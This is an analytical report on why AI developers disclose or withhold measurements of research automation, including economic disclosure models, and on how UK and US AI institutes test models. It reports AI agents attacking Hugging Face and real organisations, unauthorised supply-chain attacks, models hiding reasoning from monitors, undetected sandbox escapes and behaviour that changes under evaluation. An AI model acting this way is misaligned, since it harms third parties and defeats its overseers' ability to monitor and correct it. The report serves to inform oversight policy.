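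California's case is different because it uses both OpenAI's warnings and its reassurances. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI could have foreseen its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and points out that the company had warned about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state also argues that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and the security of its test environments. After an accident, a company's earlier warnings can help show that it knew of the danger, and its reassurances can look deceptive. Statements in favour of caution can also lead to a lawsuit. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users sued four developers for publicly agreeing to slow down.

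Silence has not worked well for OpenAI either, though lawyers might conclude from all this that a company should say nothing. The state accused OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. When the company did tell the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, the state put that admission in its complaint.

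A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it never meant to publish. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced one served on OpenAI in late September. Keeping a measurement private therefore gives a company that fears litigation only limited protection, and it would be better protected if it never made the measurement. Not measuring would be worse for safety than secrecy, because even the company's own staff would not know how far its research had been automated. No public evidence shows that a developer has avoided measuring research automation for this reason.

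It is too early to say how strong the deterrent is. By mid-November no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims, and Florida's motion was still pending. For now, companies risk legal costs and embarrassing quotations, and there is a small chance of a drastic order.

### Security and unfinished measures

OpenAI has not explained how its measurements would help an attacker. A detailed record could plausibly reveal where oversight is weak. If a company published the share of deliberately planted flaws that its reviewers missed, broken down by task, an intruder would know where to hide malicious code. So would a misbehaving agent, which is a real concern at OpenAI because its own agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. A thief might also use the record to identify which internal tools are worth stealing. Stating only that AI leads in 26% of the work would carry none of these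 risks.

Doubts about the quality of the measures are another reason to delay publishing them. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warned that OpenAI's best-known figure can sound like a claim that research goes three times as fast, which the data do not support. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and notes that the tools it measures keep changing. Even with better data, people might disagree about what it shows. Toner and colleagues reported on a workshop whose participants disagreed about how AI research works, and so might interpret the same new evidence in opposite ways.

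A developer could reasonably wait to publish until its measures improve. But the tools will keep changing, so it could always give that reason for waiting. OpenAI instead published rough figures along with the methods and their weaknesses.

### Reasons to publish

Investors and customers want to hear that AI is doing valuable work, and a developer's own research is the most convenient way to show it. Two days after OpenAI's research staff published the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, repeated it in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). Although the figure might worry a regulator, she used it to support the case for the business, in a section about how more capable models make more work worth paying for. The essay goes on to discuss revenue and returns on capital.

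OpenAI has also published how much its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, has grown in each department. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use rose 32-fold in customer support and 27-fold in engineering, and the average lawyer or recruiter at the company came to generate more than 85% of their output tokens on Codex. OpenAI sells Codex to other companies' support teams and lawyers, so these figures also advertise the product. The spending figures may also attract researchers who want plenty of computing power, since they show that some OpenAI staff use thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. OpenAI has not, however, named recruitment as a reason for publishing.

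The motive of building trust is harder to separate from damage control. OpenAI says it published the September report because the public needs to understand how AI is changing research inside the companies. Days earlier, evidence had emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it (Fortune, 2026). That gave OpenAI a particular need to look open, but the work behind the report, including classifying months of agent logs, must have started well before that week.

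Publishing early can also shape later rules. OpenAI says it wants to encourage a norm of disclosure and help the field agree on standards, and it has called for mandatory public tracking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* covered that demand alongside the research milestone, so the company got credit for both. If a regulator later asks every developer for figures, it will probably start from those that already exist, many of which OpenAI will have chosen. The company also has a commercial interest in rules that bind everyone. Claims Journal reports that, in response to Florida's motion, its spokesperson asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company".

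### Why silence should fail

Some of these reasons favour publication and others oppose it, so one cannot predict what a developer will do just by listing them. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, mainly for companies deciding what to tell investors. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, calls this branch of the literature "discretionary-based disclosure", because it concerns information that managers are free to release or withhold.

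Two papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, consider a seller who knows the quality of a product and can stay silent about it but cannot lie. Both show that the seller cannot hide poor quality by staying silent, because buyers infer it from the silence.

Suppose product quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and no seller discloses it. Buyers will assume the average, 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 does better by disclosing. Once those sellers do, buyers know that a silent seller must be below 0.5, and lower their estimate to 0.25. Then every seller above 0.25 discloses, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling. It stops only when everyone has disclosed except the seller with the worst product, who has nothing to gain.

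If this argument applied to AI developers, they would not keep their measurements private. But it depends on strong assumptions. Disclosure must be free and truthful, and buyers must know that the seller has the information and draw the right conclusion from silence. Buyers must also agree on whether higher or lower values are better. Two later papers each dropped one of these assumptions.

### The price of disclosure

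Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a proprietary cost, which is what a company loses when others use the information it releases. According to Zhu's slides on the paper, disclosure in this model reduces the company's value by a fixed amount *c*. Managers disclose only news above a threshold, where the benefit of being believed outweighs the cost. Investors can no longer infer from silence that the news is bad, because it may be fairly good but not good enough to justify the cost of disclosure.

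A simplified version that leaves out investors' dislike of risk fits research automation well. Let *v* be the degree to which a developer has automated its research, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer knows *v*, and everyone knows that it does. It can publish the true figure at a cost of *c* or stay silent. Assume first that the audience rewards automation one for one, as an enthusiastic investor might. Publishing is then worth *v* − *c*, and silence is worth the average *v* among silent developers.

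Developers with low automation will be the silent ones. Call the cut-off *x*. The silent developers lie between 0 and *x*, so their average is *x*/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must gain the same either way:

*x* − *c* = *x*/2, which gives *x* = 2*c*.

If disclosure has a cost of 0.1, only developers above 0.2 disclose. A developer at 0.15 would net only 0.05 by publishing, so it prefers to let the audience assume 0.1. The cut-off falls to zero when the cost is zero, which is the 1981 result, and nobody discloses when the cost is 0.5 or more.

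Now replace the investor with a regulator who dislikes automation. Each unit that the regulator believes in costs the developer *k*, through tighter safeguards or closer supervision. Publishing is worth −*kv* − *c*. This time developers with high automation keep quiet. If they are the ones above a cut-off *y*, their average is (1 + *y*)/2, and a developer at the cut-off is indifferent when

−*ky* − *c* = −*k*(1 + *y*)/2, which gives *y* = 1 − 2*c*/*k*.

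With *c* = 0.1 and *k* = 1, only developers with measurements below 0.8 disclose them. The top fifth stay silent, and theirs are the measurements a regulator most wants to see. A developer at 0.9 would lose 1.0 by publishing but only 0.9 by staying silent.

A regulator who understood the model could still infer from a developer's silence that it was in the top fifth of the range, but not where in that fifth. If 0 to 1 stood for Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, silent developers would fall between 4 ("leads") and 5 ("autonomous"). Much of the debate over recursive self-improvement is about the step from 4 to 5.

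Doubling the penalty to *k* = 2 raises the cut-off to 0.9, so harsher treatment produces more disclosure. This happens because the regulator also penalises silent developers, on the assumption that they are highly automated. Investors can do this because they can mark down a share price on suspicion alone, but courts and many regulators generally need evidence. If they could penalise only what a developer had published, silent developers would face no penalty, and no developer with automation above zero would disclose, even if disclosure were free. This is probably closer to the position of a company facing the lawsuits of 2026.

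In practice, investors and regulators both see what a developer publishes. If investors reward automation one for one while regulators penalise it at rate *k*, the net reward for each unit is 1 − *k*. When *k* is close to 1, the two nearly cancel, and it hardly matters to the developer how automated they believe it is. If publishing costs 0.1, no developer would publish for any *k* between 0.8 and 1.2, whatever its level of automation. A company could therefore keep quiet even if it had nothing alarming to hide.

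The fixed cost is the least realistic part of the example. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) analyses companies for which a larger information advantage also raises the cost of disclosure. That seems right for AI, since a developer that is much further ahead than outsiders realise has the most to reveal and would probably lose the most by doing so. If *c* rises with *v* in the regulator's case, the developers with the highest *v* have even more reason to stay silent.

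### When nobody knows that a measurement exists

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) found that managers may stay silent even when disclosure is free. Dye dropped the assumption that investors know the company has the information. Without that knowledge, they cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no information to disclose.

In the regulator's case, let *q* be the probability that a developer has measured its automation, and set the cost of disclosure to zero. Developers without a measurement have nothing to publish, and their average level is 0.5. Developers with one stay silent if they are above a cut-off *y*. The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer combines the two groups:

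[(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*(1 − *y*)(1 + *y*)/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *y*)].

At the cut-off, publishing and silence must leave the regulator with the same belief, so this estimate has to equal *y*. The equation simplifies to *qy*² − 2*y* + 1 = 0, and therefore

*y* = (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*.

If outsiders think there is a three-in-four chance that a developer has the measurement, the cut-off is two-thirds. Among developers that have measured, the top third stay silent even though publishing is free, and the regulator treats each of them as if its value were 0.67. If outsiders were certain that the measurement existed (*q* = 1), every developer would disclose. Adding back the earlier cost of 0.1, with *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.75, lowers the cut-off to about 0.56, so about 44% of developers with data stay silent.

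Each task in a capability taxonomy has its own value of *q*. Outsiders know that a software company can count the lines of code its agents write, so refusing to give that number would look suspicious. It is much less obvious that a company has rated how well AI chooses between research directions, so withholding that rating would not look suspicious. Before Epoch AI published its list in June 2026, outsiders would have struggled to name the missing figures. The list gave them names for the tasks, and OpenAI's use of it in September confirmed that at least one developer can sort its agents' work into those categories. Readers would now notice if a future OpenAI report left out the monitoring of training runs.

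Similarly, by blacking out estimates of algorithmic progress in METR's assessment, Anthropic confirmed that such estimates exist. Insiders may also know more than the public about who measures what. Toner and colleagues write that private conversations, some at their closed workshop, confirmed that the heavy use of AI in company research was real and "not merely marketing hype".

Dye's argument also limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of evidence for a hidden taxonomy, because a developer that concealed a complete one would look the same from outside as a developer that had never made one. This uncertainty is a reason to ask developers which measurements they keep, but it does not justify assuming that hidden records exist.

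### Does the model fit what developers did?

Some disclosures from 2026 are consistent with developers sharing the measurements that suit them. Google reported no significant acceleration, a result a developer would gladly show a worried regulator. OpenAI reported heavy and rising use of agents, and its finance chief presented the figure to an audience that welcomes such news.

Developers have dozens of measurements of automation and can choose which to publish, whereas the simple model assumes a single number that they either disclose exactly or withhold. Most of the figures they published appeal to investors or customers and could not trigger a safeguard. A developer can therefore look open while revealing little about the questions where an answer could bring a penalty. Developers can also use vague wording, such as "less than two", which is true of both 1.1 and 1.97.

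Anthropic is the hardest case for the model to explain. It had the highest published estimate of acceleration and a threshold just above it, so under the regulator's version of the model it should have stayed silent. Instead it gave METR access and allowed it to publish a figure of 1.9. Perhaps investors and safety-minded recruits reward openness enough to outweigh the penalty, or little secrecy was left to protect once the company had said in its share filing that it might soon meet the threshold. The model can accommodate either explanation with a suitable choice of *k*, which is a weakness, because being able to fit any behaviour after the fact doesn't explain why it happened.

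OpenAI's second report also suggests that lawsuits are not a complete explanation for secrecy, since litigation did not stop the company from publishing it. The report appeared on 18 November, six days after the nonprofits sued and two days after California did. It disclosed more than the first report, adding an overall capability index, OpenAI's own version of the ECI, which comes closer to measuring the pace of progress than a count of agents does. However, the report may have been ready before the suits, and outsiders cannot see what lawyers removed from it.

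An investor might read that report's 75% failure rate on complex inference coding as bad news. A judge deciding whether to halt self-improving AI would find it reassuring, along with OpenAI's comment, quoted by Udinmwen, that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI could give both audiences something by publishing a mixed record, even though they want opposite things.

The model doesn't explain why a company would ask the government to make disclosure compulsory. In the version with investors, a highly automated developer already publishes by choice, and in the version with regulators it prefers not to publish. One possible explanation is that a developer that publishes alone gives away its secrets, but under a common rule it would see its rivals' figures in return. The request may also carry little risk while no such law is close, or OpenAI's leaders may mean what they say about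 informed public debate. Seeing how OpenAI behaves under an actual rule would help to distinguish these explanations, particularly if the rule covered bottlenecks and causes as well as hours of agent time.

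## How do the UK and US institutes track AI progress?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart both test models before public release under voluntary agreements with developers, so governments do not have to rely entirely on what developers choose to publish. AISI has published enough for outsiders to follow several capabilities over a few years. The American institute has completed dozens of evaluations but published little about American models. No public document shows that either institute tracks how much of a developer's own research is now done by AI.

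### AISI's early tests

AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes itself as the largest government team in the world dedicated to AI safety and security research. It has tested models since November 2023. At the AI Safety Summit that month, several AI companies committed to government evaluations (techUK, 2024). techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, also said that AISI would keep its methods and detailed results private to prevent manipulation.

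Because AISI could not test every system, in its first year it concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best general-purpose models of the day, as it explained in October 2024. Its results therefore describe the most advanced AI at each date, not the typical product.

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI's list of posts also shows that it paid for Epoch AI's 2024 interviews with AI researchers, the source of the four-stage picture of the research pipeline. The interviewers' questions included how one might test a model's ability to do AI research. AISI was therefore working on this question well before developers began to publish figures on it.

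### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

In December 2025, after two years of testing, AISI published its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on tests of more than 30 systems and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. It covers six domains: cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards against misuse, and effects on society.

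The institutes' methods range from question sets that a computer can mark to experiments with people. In a "human uplift" study, for example, researchers compare participants who can use a language model with a control group that has only the internet. In one such study, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the control group's odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
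|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Success on 11 self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% for two models (summer 2025) |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, against PhD-level experts | 40% lower (2022) | Up to 60% higher (2025) |
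| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

The biology scores are easy to misread. AISI designed the questions to be hard, and the experts averaged only 38%, so a model that beat them by 60% in relative terms got about 61% right.

Most of the charts plot the best score that any model had reached by each date, so the line stays flat when a new model scores below the previous best. This is reasonable when the aim is to know what the best available AI can do. But a model with a lucky run can raise the line permanently. AISI limits this by having each model attempt each task ten times.

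For cyber tasks, AISI also adopted METR's "time horizon" method. Experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and AISI finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling time had shortened to a few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. A doubling time of four months would mean eightfold growth a year.

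This is an independent sign that AI progress has sped up, but only in one narrow area. The result also depends on how AISI runs the tests. In the summer of 2026, the institute found that letting an agent use more computing changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A trend in scores can therefore reflect changes in the testing as well as in the models.

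The *Trends Report* does not name any model or company. In its comparison of safeguards, for example, "Model B" took about 40 times as much expert effort to defeat as another model, but readers cannot tell who made either one. They therefore cannot check whether the developer that reports the heaviest use of agents also has the fastest-improving models.

According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the *Trends Report* is not meant to make policy recommendations, and AISI intends to publish it regularly. AISI's list of posts included no second edition as of late October 2026.

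### Testing for AI research skills

AISI's autonomy tests are the most relevant to AI research automation. They include a simplified AI research and development task, which AISI chose because of the risk that AI could dramatically speed up its own development. Other tasks test for self-replication and for skills a model would need before it could act dangerously on its own.

AISI has therefore followed at least one relevant ability across several generations of models. But the public can learn little from this, because the text of the *Trends Report* gives no separate score for the AI research tasks. The chapter it refers readers to for more on the autonomy tasks covers self-replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The rise from under 5% to over 40% is for well-defined software tasks. This is useful evidence because coding takes up a large share of AI research,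 but it does not show how well models design experiments or interpret results.

The 11 self-replication tasks include passing the identity checks needed for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best models did well at acquiring money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. AISI warned that the tasks were simplified versions of the real actions.

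AISI also interviewed experts inside and outside government, reviewed the literature and held a workshop for *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published in autumn 2025. The study identified eight limitations of current systems compared with AI that could automate most cognitive work, along with evidence that would show progress on each. Evidence of progress on hard-to-verify tasks might be an AI winning an essay competition that a computer cannot mark. Evidence of progress on original insight might be AI-written papers in top journals or a higher share of AI-generated hypotheses that turn out to be right.

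Other limitations concern long tasks, messy environments, reliability and learning on the job. Most of the experts agreed that AI's failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming. Some added that using AI to assist with or automate AI research is among the most likely routes to AI that can do most cognitive work. AI's weaknesses in original insight and in hard-to-verify tasks probably matter most for AI research, because choosing an experiment and judging its result require both abilities.

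The study has two drawbacks as a tracking tool. AISI mostly interviewed people who think that scaling up language models will be enough, so the study reflects one side of an ongoing dispute. It also describes the AI of 2025, when humans still outperformed AI on tasks longer than a few hours. At the time, METR's trend suggested that models would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. AISI promised to keep following progress, but as of late October 2026 it had posted no update scoring newer models against the same indicators.

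Some of AISI's work in 2026 came closer to examining how companies use AI in their own research. In April it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July it reported early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch their own agents. The July work is the closest AISI has publicly come to examining the research pipeline, because it tested something developers use in-house rather than a model they plan to sell. However, it addresses oversight of the agents, not how much of the research they do or how much they speed it up.

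### AISI's access to models

AISI depends on developers for access. It has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are now emerging earlier, during AI development. It also says that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, and proposes to help them agree on good practice instead.

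For the *Trends Report*, developers gave AISI API access to model checkpoints (saved versions of a model). Some checkpoints predated public release or had different safeguards from the public version. AISI often could not train the models further to see what else they might be able to do. It warned that, for this and other reasons, its results might underestimate the models' abilities.

Developers also receive the findings. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says companies use them to strengthen their safeguards. It also says AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence science agencies, so some people in government may know considerably more than the public. The factsheet does not describe what AISI passes on to them.

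By 2026 AISI was naming many of the models it tested. It published reports on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of the model. To see what the model would attempt, AISI turned off the filters meant to block cyberattacks. Other AI models simulated the entire environment, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Because the report names all three, readers can follow one developer's models over time, which the *Trends Report* did not allow.

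In August AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most testing around the start of October. The pause may have left a gap in the record, and the new rules could make later results harder to compare with earlier ones, because an agent with less internet access may do worse on the same task.

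### Which models are hardest to monitor?

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its clearest example yet of tracking a property over time, in this case monitorability. AISI defines this as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers commonly monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works.

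The institute had warned in May that this could get harder. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities to assess how oversight might change. AISI then began to track the relevant properties in its pre-deployment tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI calls monitorability a priority in the accompanying blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

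凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the results, describes three of the tests. In one, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. A monitor that reads reasoning text would have no text to check when a model works this way.

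In another test, AISI asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to do this, the test shows that they can hide reasoning but doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

The third test measured how often a model could break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can do, without setting off a monitor that saw only its actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded undetected, up from less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

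AISI still publishes some results without naming the model's developer. For example, it tested a model under the code name DERWENT and found an undetected escape rate of 32%, between the rates for the earlier models and the rate for Mythos 5.2.

A developer that hands its research to agents relies on monitors to catch their mistakes, so these findings suggest that one condition for safely automating AI research is getting harder to meet. AISI ran the tests in its own simulations, so they do not show how well any particular company supervises its agents. A company may have better monitors or stronger sandboxes.

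### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

The American institute, CAISI, grew out of a 2023 executive order under President Biden. It continued to test models under President Trump, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that observers had expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI.

The US institute made its first agreements with developers in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026 it had renegotiated them to reflect instructions from the secretary of commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Neither Axios nor the government's announcement specified which terms had changed.

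On 5 May 2026 the centre, which is housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for tests before and after a model's release, as well as other research. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day.

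By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on highly advanced models that had not been released. This figure is not directly comparable with AISI's count of more than 30 systems, because one system can go through several evaluations. NIST did not list the models, dates or results, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI repeated the same tests on each new model or ran separate studies.

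Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, since a model that refuses a dangerous request might still be able to carry it out. Staff from other parts of government can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators could use information about weapons or cyberattacks that the government would not put in a public benchmark.

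NIST says this work is meant to build understanding of AI's capabilities and risks for national security, encourage voluntary improvements to products, and follow international competition in AI. NIST's description does not mention AI research automation. The classified tests might cover research automation, but nothing public shows that they do. The available documents describe evaluating models one at a time and contain no trend analysis like AISI's.

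### What CAISI has published

The centre has been more open about Chinese models than about American ones. Axios cites its published evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that testing continued under the new administration. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI released a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found it less capable at cyber tasks than the leading American models whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) are not public.

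For American models, CAISI's public record consists mainly of a total count of evaluations and the two joint evaluations from late 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI appears to have published no later report devoted to a named American model. AISI, by contrast, has published several reports on individual American models that it tested under voluntary agreements, so such agreements need not prevent publication.

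The difference grew in June 2026. The administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), a second-hand account of a newspaper report that relied on unnamed sources. The Kimi K3 assessment came out about six weeks later, so either the instruction did not cover Chinese models or the centre made an exception for joint work with the British.

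The resulting record could mislead a casual reader, because reports that compare Chinese models with American ones show which side is ahead but are a poor guide to how fast American developers are advancing. If Chinese models trail by the same margin two years in a row, the leading American models might have improved a little or a lot in between.

### Changes in the second half of 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test hacking ability. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that the administration did not disclose the document, the measures to be used or when companies would start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*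 reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents about it.

After meeting company executives at the end of September, President Trump also announced a voluntary AI safety pact, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. At about the same time, CAISI became CAISSI as part of the administration's switch to the term "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

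The centre also had unsettled leadership and a less clear place in government. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out as director after four days, and Chris Fall had replaced him by May. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) added that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

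The centre has largely stopped publishing its research, but some of its work is still public. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). In October the company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST itself launched a platform in July that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere.

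The US government therefore still publishes some of its methods for testing AI, but little about how the leading American models perform. The uplift guidance might eventually help with tracking research automation, because the speed researchers gain from using AI is a form of uplift. The centre has not announced a study measuring this at AI developers.

### The two institutes compared

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI, now CAISSI (US) |
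|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department; voluntary agreements with developers | Part of the Commerce Department; voluntary agreements with developers |
| Access | Models before and after release, sometimes without the usual safeguards; often no ability to train them further | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Domains tested | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, effects on society | Capabilities and risks related to national security |
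| Secrecy | Withholds details of high-risk tests; some models unnamed | Can test in classified settings; does not list its evaluations |
| Publication | A trend report and many reports on named models | Reports on Chinese models, two joint reports on American models in 2024, guidance on methods |
| AI research automation | Scores on simplified AI research tasks across models; nothing public on how developers use them | Nothing public |

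Both institutes can test only what developers agree to show them. They differ mainly in how much they publish. AISI's publications let readers follow how models are becoming more capable and harder to monitor, whereas the public knows little more about CAISI's evaluations than that they took place.

### What tests of a finished model leave out

Suppose two companies each release a model that completes 60% of AISI's hour-long software tasks. At one, several hundred researchers built the model over a year and used AI mainly to fix bugs. At the other, a small team built the model in six months, with agents running most of the experiments. The second company has automated much more of its research, but both models get the same score.

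Repeating the test on later models would help a little, because the second company's scores might rise faster. But as with Google's capability index, no one could tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from AI and how much from chips, data or staff.

Pre-deployment evaluations can also come late, because the company's own staff may already have been using the model for weeks or months. If Willison's guess about OpenAI's spending chart is right, researchers there were using the model that became GPT-6 Astra well before its release. CAISI has tested unreleased models, which could shorten this delay, but it has not disclosed how soon after training it receives them.

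A company's own agents also have access to private code, internal tools and large amounts of computing power. Part of that advantage comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or break up a task. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, by almost 40%. On its cyber tasks, AISI's own best scaffold reached a 25% success rate using about 13% as much computing power as a basic one needed. A government test with weaker tools could therefore underestimate what a model does inside the company that made it.

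Tests can also overstate what models can do, because test tasks have clear goals and checkable answers, which much research lacks. In practice, OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability on far shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI found no signs of deliberate underperformance in more than 2,700 records of past tests, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and changed its behaviour.

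A low score is generally more informative about AI research automation than a high one. If the best model fails at simplified AI research even with good tools and plenty of computing power, agents are unlikely to be running whole research projects. A high score shows only that they might be, because the company may lack the chips to run many agents, or its staff may not trust them with important decisions.

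An evaluator would have to look inside a company to learn what agents do there in practice, as METR did at Anthropic. AISI has moved closer to this by working on companies' internal monitors, but no public document shows that either institute has had access as broad as METR's.

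## Why do public evaluators withhold their results?

Government evaluators keep secret both their own information, mainly their test questions, and that of developers, such as the abilities of an unreleased model. They have good reasons to withhold most test questions. Their reasons for withholding scores are weaker, and several no longer apply once the model is released.

### Questions that leak into training data

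Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. If an institute publishes a test with its answers, copies can end up in that text, and a later model may recall an answer instead of working it out, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks in a test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 30% of all the tasks. It gets all of those right and 40% of the rest, so it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%. Later models have had more chances to absorb the answers, so contamination can also make progress look faster than it is.

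Questions can leak during testing too, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record whatever the evaluator types. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore suggests guarantees that developers will not log the tests. AISI wants to tell developers enough for them to trust its results without revealing its full method. To guard against a similar problem in its own work, it refines its prompts and tools on one set of tasks and scores the model on another.

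Contamination is a strong reason to withhold questions, answers and records of a model's attempts, which may contain solutions, but a poor reason to withhold scores. Training data that included another model's score of 58% would not help a model answer the questions. The main exception is when a developer can submit many versions of its model and see the exact score each time, because it could gradually tune the model to the hidden test.

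Even some of the questions could be made public. AISI has private sets of more than 280 questions each in biology and in chemistry. If it published 20 from one set, a later model that would otherwise score 60% could gain about three percentage points by memorising them. AISI could prevent this by excluding those 20 from the score. It could also publish whole sets after replacing them. It already gives away Inspect, the software that runs its tests.

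### Results that help attackers

Some test material is dangerous to publish. A good answer to a question about recovering a virus gives working instructions, and anyone can use a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards until the developer fixes the weakness. AISI's *Trends Report* leaves out the details of high-risk tasks for this reason. Even a bare list of tasks could be revealing, because AISI bases its tests on possible paths to harm, and mapping those paths in detail often requires sensitive information about the people who might follow them.

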